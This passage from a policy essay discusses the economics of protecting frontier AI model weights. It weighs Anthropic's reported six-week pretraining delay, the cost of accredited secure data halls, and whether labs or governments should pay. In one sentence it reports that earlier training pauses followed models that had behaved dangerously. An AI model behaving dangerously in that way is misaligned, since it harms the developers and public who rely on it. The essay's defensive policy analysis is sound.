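In November 2026 Anthropic showed that a leading lab will accept some delay for the sake of security. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that the delay was mainly to allow time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He added that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

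Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing its models. Both labs had paused some training earlier in the year, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. Nolan (2026) links those pauses to models that had behaved dangerously, so the November delay is better evidence of what a lab will give up in advance.

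Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers it less significant. Modelling by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two views are compatible because Anthropic's other research continued, so a late start to one training run can matter commercially and still have little effect on the field's overall progress.

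In the example hall, six weeks of idle equipment would cost about $92 million. Anthropic probably lost much less per chip, since it could use its machines for other work. The delay was also partly for alignment, so security accounts for only some of it.

Six weeks is long enough to tighten network limits or review who has access, but too short to build and accredit a Red Zone. A 12-month approval would take almost nine times as long. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most in ordinary circumstances, so a lab that stopped training for the whole approval period could lose that lead. Anthropic's decision therefore supports running approval alongside construction while other halls keep working, but it isn't evidence that a lab would stop for a year.

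### Who should pay

The lab is the obvious candidate to pay, because it owns the weights and profits from them. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Even the high-case total for the example hall is about 2 percent of that. If the cost is spread over five years of constant use, the protective measures would add 5 to 17 cents to each hour of a chip's time, which rents for around $3. ynet warns that stronger security could cost the labs a lot, but these figures suggest that lost time would hurt them more than the expense.

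A lab that rents its data hall would have to agree with its landlord on who pays for accreditation. Stolley and colleagues expect higher rents for accredited space and advise landlords to consider how long the tenant will stay. For an AI hall, the lease should also set out who bears the cost of idle chips if approval comes late, which could exceed the construction bill.

Nevo argues that labs will spend too little on security if left alone. They bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a lab that invests heavily falls behind if its competitors do not. IAPS agrees with the first point. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser quoted by Faisal, thinks the labs' security spending doesn't match the risks they describe, and that the government should require more.

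*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of competition. Responsible practices attract good recruits, and rival companies then copy the practices to keep up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and admits that competition also pushes standards down. Investors did not seem to mind the November announcement. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

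The recruitment argument is less convincing for physical security than for other kinds of safety work. Outsiders cannot easily see how good a lab's security is, and some researchers would rather work where they can keep their phones with them. Customers may be a better source of pressure. IAPS wants a published standard partly so that companies can prove their security to customers, investors and insurers, who could then reward it.

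Delay can also protect a lab's lead. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of its rivals and a theft of its newest weights would erase that lead. A one-month delay to improve security is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 11 percentage points. An 18-month delay could never be justified this way, because it is longer than the lead itself. The calculation leaves out the harm a theft would do to everyone else, which would justify a longer delay for society than for the company.

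That harm to outsiders is the best reason for public money. Nevo proposes that the government own full-scale SL5 facilities and run them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. At Huang's prices, $30 billion would buy about 550 megawatts of data center capacity without special security, so most of the money in Nevo's estimate would probably go to the data center itself. Taxpayers should not have to buy chips for profitable companies, though the government could recover the money through rent.

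It would make more sense for labs to pay for their own buildings, guards and vetting. The government could pay for what labs cannot buy, such as clearance investigations and attack tests by intelligence agencies, and for the small prototype facilities that Nevo wants to build first. A legal minimum for security would stop a careless lab from gaining an advantage. According to Ortutay, Amodei's essay calls for something close to this: blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.
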